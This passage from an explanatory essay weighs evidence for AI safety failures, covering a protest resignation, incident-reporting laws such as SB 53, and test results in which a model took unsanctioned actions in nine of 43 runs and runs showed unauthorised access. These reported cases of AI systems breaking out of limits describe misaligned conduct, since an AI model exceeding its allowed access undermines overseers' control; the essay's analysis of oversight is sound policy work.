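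Robinson saw the safety work behind several launches and gave up his job in protest, so his warning deserves more weight than a critic's opinion. But his central claim is about culture, which is hard to verify. A dated account of a test that managers cancelled would be better evidence, because other employees and internal documents could confirm or refute it. The number of resignations is less useful because it depends on how many safety staff a firm employs, and a firm with hardly any can have only a few protest resignations.

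California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but whistleblowers can reveal only what they happen to see. Mandatory incident reporting would be more systematic, but at the end of 2026 the rules still cover very little. No federal law clearly requires American developers to report an AI system that breaks out of its limits. The New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident as SB 53, and Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met it. In Europe, the AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack insufficient, though it is still unclear whether the company had to report the attack.

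Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have also signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Unless they publish proof that they comply, outsiders will find the accord as hard to check as the 2023 promises.

A wider definition would include more incidents, but regulators would also need to know how many tests produced them. In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. In the first review of its own tests, Anthropic found unauthorised access in about 0.004% of runs. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet and given it one kind of hacking challenge, whereas Anthropic searched a huge and varied collection of tests. To compare developers fairly, regulators would need each report to include the number of runs, the kind of task, the model's internet access and which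 safeguards were switched off.
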